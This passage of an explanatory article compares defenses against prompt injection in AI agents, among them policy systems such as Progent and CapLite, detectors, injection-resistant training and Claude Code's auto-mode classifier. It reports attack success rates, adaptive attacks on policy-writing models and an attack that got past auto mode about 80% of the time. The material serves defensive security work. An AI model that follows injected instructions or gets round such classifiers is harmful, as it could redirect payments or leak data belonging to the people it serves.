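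Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both writing the policies and running the agent. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. An adaptive attack aimed at the policy-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the attack from that model also made it less effective against the agent. They tried only one adaptive attack, on part of AgentDojo, and their company, LaunchSafe, develops security tools based on this kind of design.

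Later tests are somewhat reassuring. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense, 28.0% against the detector PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent. Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks specifically to target CapLite's design, and neither succeeded in 272 total attempts.

There is also reason to expect these designs to hold up better than detectors, because even an attacker who completely controls the model can't make fixed code accept a payee that the policy forbids. The attacker has to find a mistake in the policy or the labels, mislead the model that writes them, or achieve the goal with permitted actions. CapLite removes the policy-writing model as a target. However, nobody has yet tested these designs as broadly or independently as detectors.

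Another option is to train the agent's model to resist injections. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that none of four adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic trained this way. That is close to Progent's result in *AutoDojo*, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. A company can combine a well-trained model with fixed limits, which then matter only when the model fails.

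### Whether a partial detector is worth having

A company that gets most of its protection from fixed limits may question whether it still needs a detector. Willison argued in September 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He prefers to remove something the attack requires. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, be exposed to untrusted content and have a way to send data out. Willison thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove.

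AI companies use detectors as one layer among several. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that defenses can't rely only on filtering inputs, and it describes its own approach as layered. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where it has them but also offers a detector, Prompt Shields.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, so the user isn't asked about each one. The classifier judges actions as well as text, but it can still miss attacks, as a content detector can.

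Willison summarizes Anthropic's evidence on auto mode. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 injection attempts failed against three recent Claude models running in auto mode.

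Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points to the 11% it would miss and wants more independent confirmation. Later that month, he described an attack on auto mode, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, that worked about 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from a website. He also endorsed Rehberger's advice to run such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections they can use.

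In June, Willison reported that about 6,000 attempts had failed to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. He took this as a sign that training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%, but they are much weaker evidence about how a more skilled attacker would do.

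None of these companies proposes relying on a content detector alone, so the two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. How much a detector's misses matter depends on what the agent is able to do. If the purchasing assistant can pay only accounts on file, an email that gets past the detector can't redirect money, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useful for reducing misleading summaries. If the assistant takes account numbers from emails, the same detector is the only thing protecting the company's money, and Willison's objection applies in full. Human approval isn't automatically safer, as the 13.6% figure shows, so the company should save it for a few decisions and give the person independent information.

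### What each decision can rest on

For the purchasing assistant, the decisions could be divided like this:

| Decision | What it may rest on | How to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Which characters reach the model | Fixed rule | Delete banned characters as the last step of cleaning |
| Which tools a task may use | Fixed rule | Set the permissions before the agent reads any untrusted content |
| Which account receives a payment | Fixed rule | Use only the account on file |
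| Whether an invoice matches its order | Fixed rule | Compare the amount with the company's records |
| Who may receive confidential prices | Fixed rule | Check every recipient against a list of permitted readers |
| Whether to alert security staff to an email | Detector | Send an alert above a chosen score |
| Which suspicious emails a person reads first | Detector | Sort them by score |
| Whether to leave a review out of a product summary | Detector | Withhold the flagged review and tell the buyer |
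| Whether a supplier has really changed its bank | Neither | Call the supplier on the number already on file |
| Whether the goods arrived | Neither | Check with the warehouse |
| Whether to pay more than the order allows | Neither | Ask a manager, who checks with the supplier |
| Whether a summary is reliable enough for a major purchase | Neither | Have the buyer read the original documents and check important claims elsewhere |
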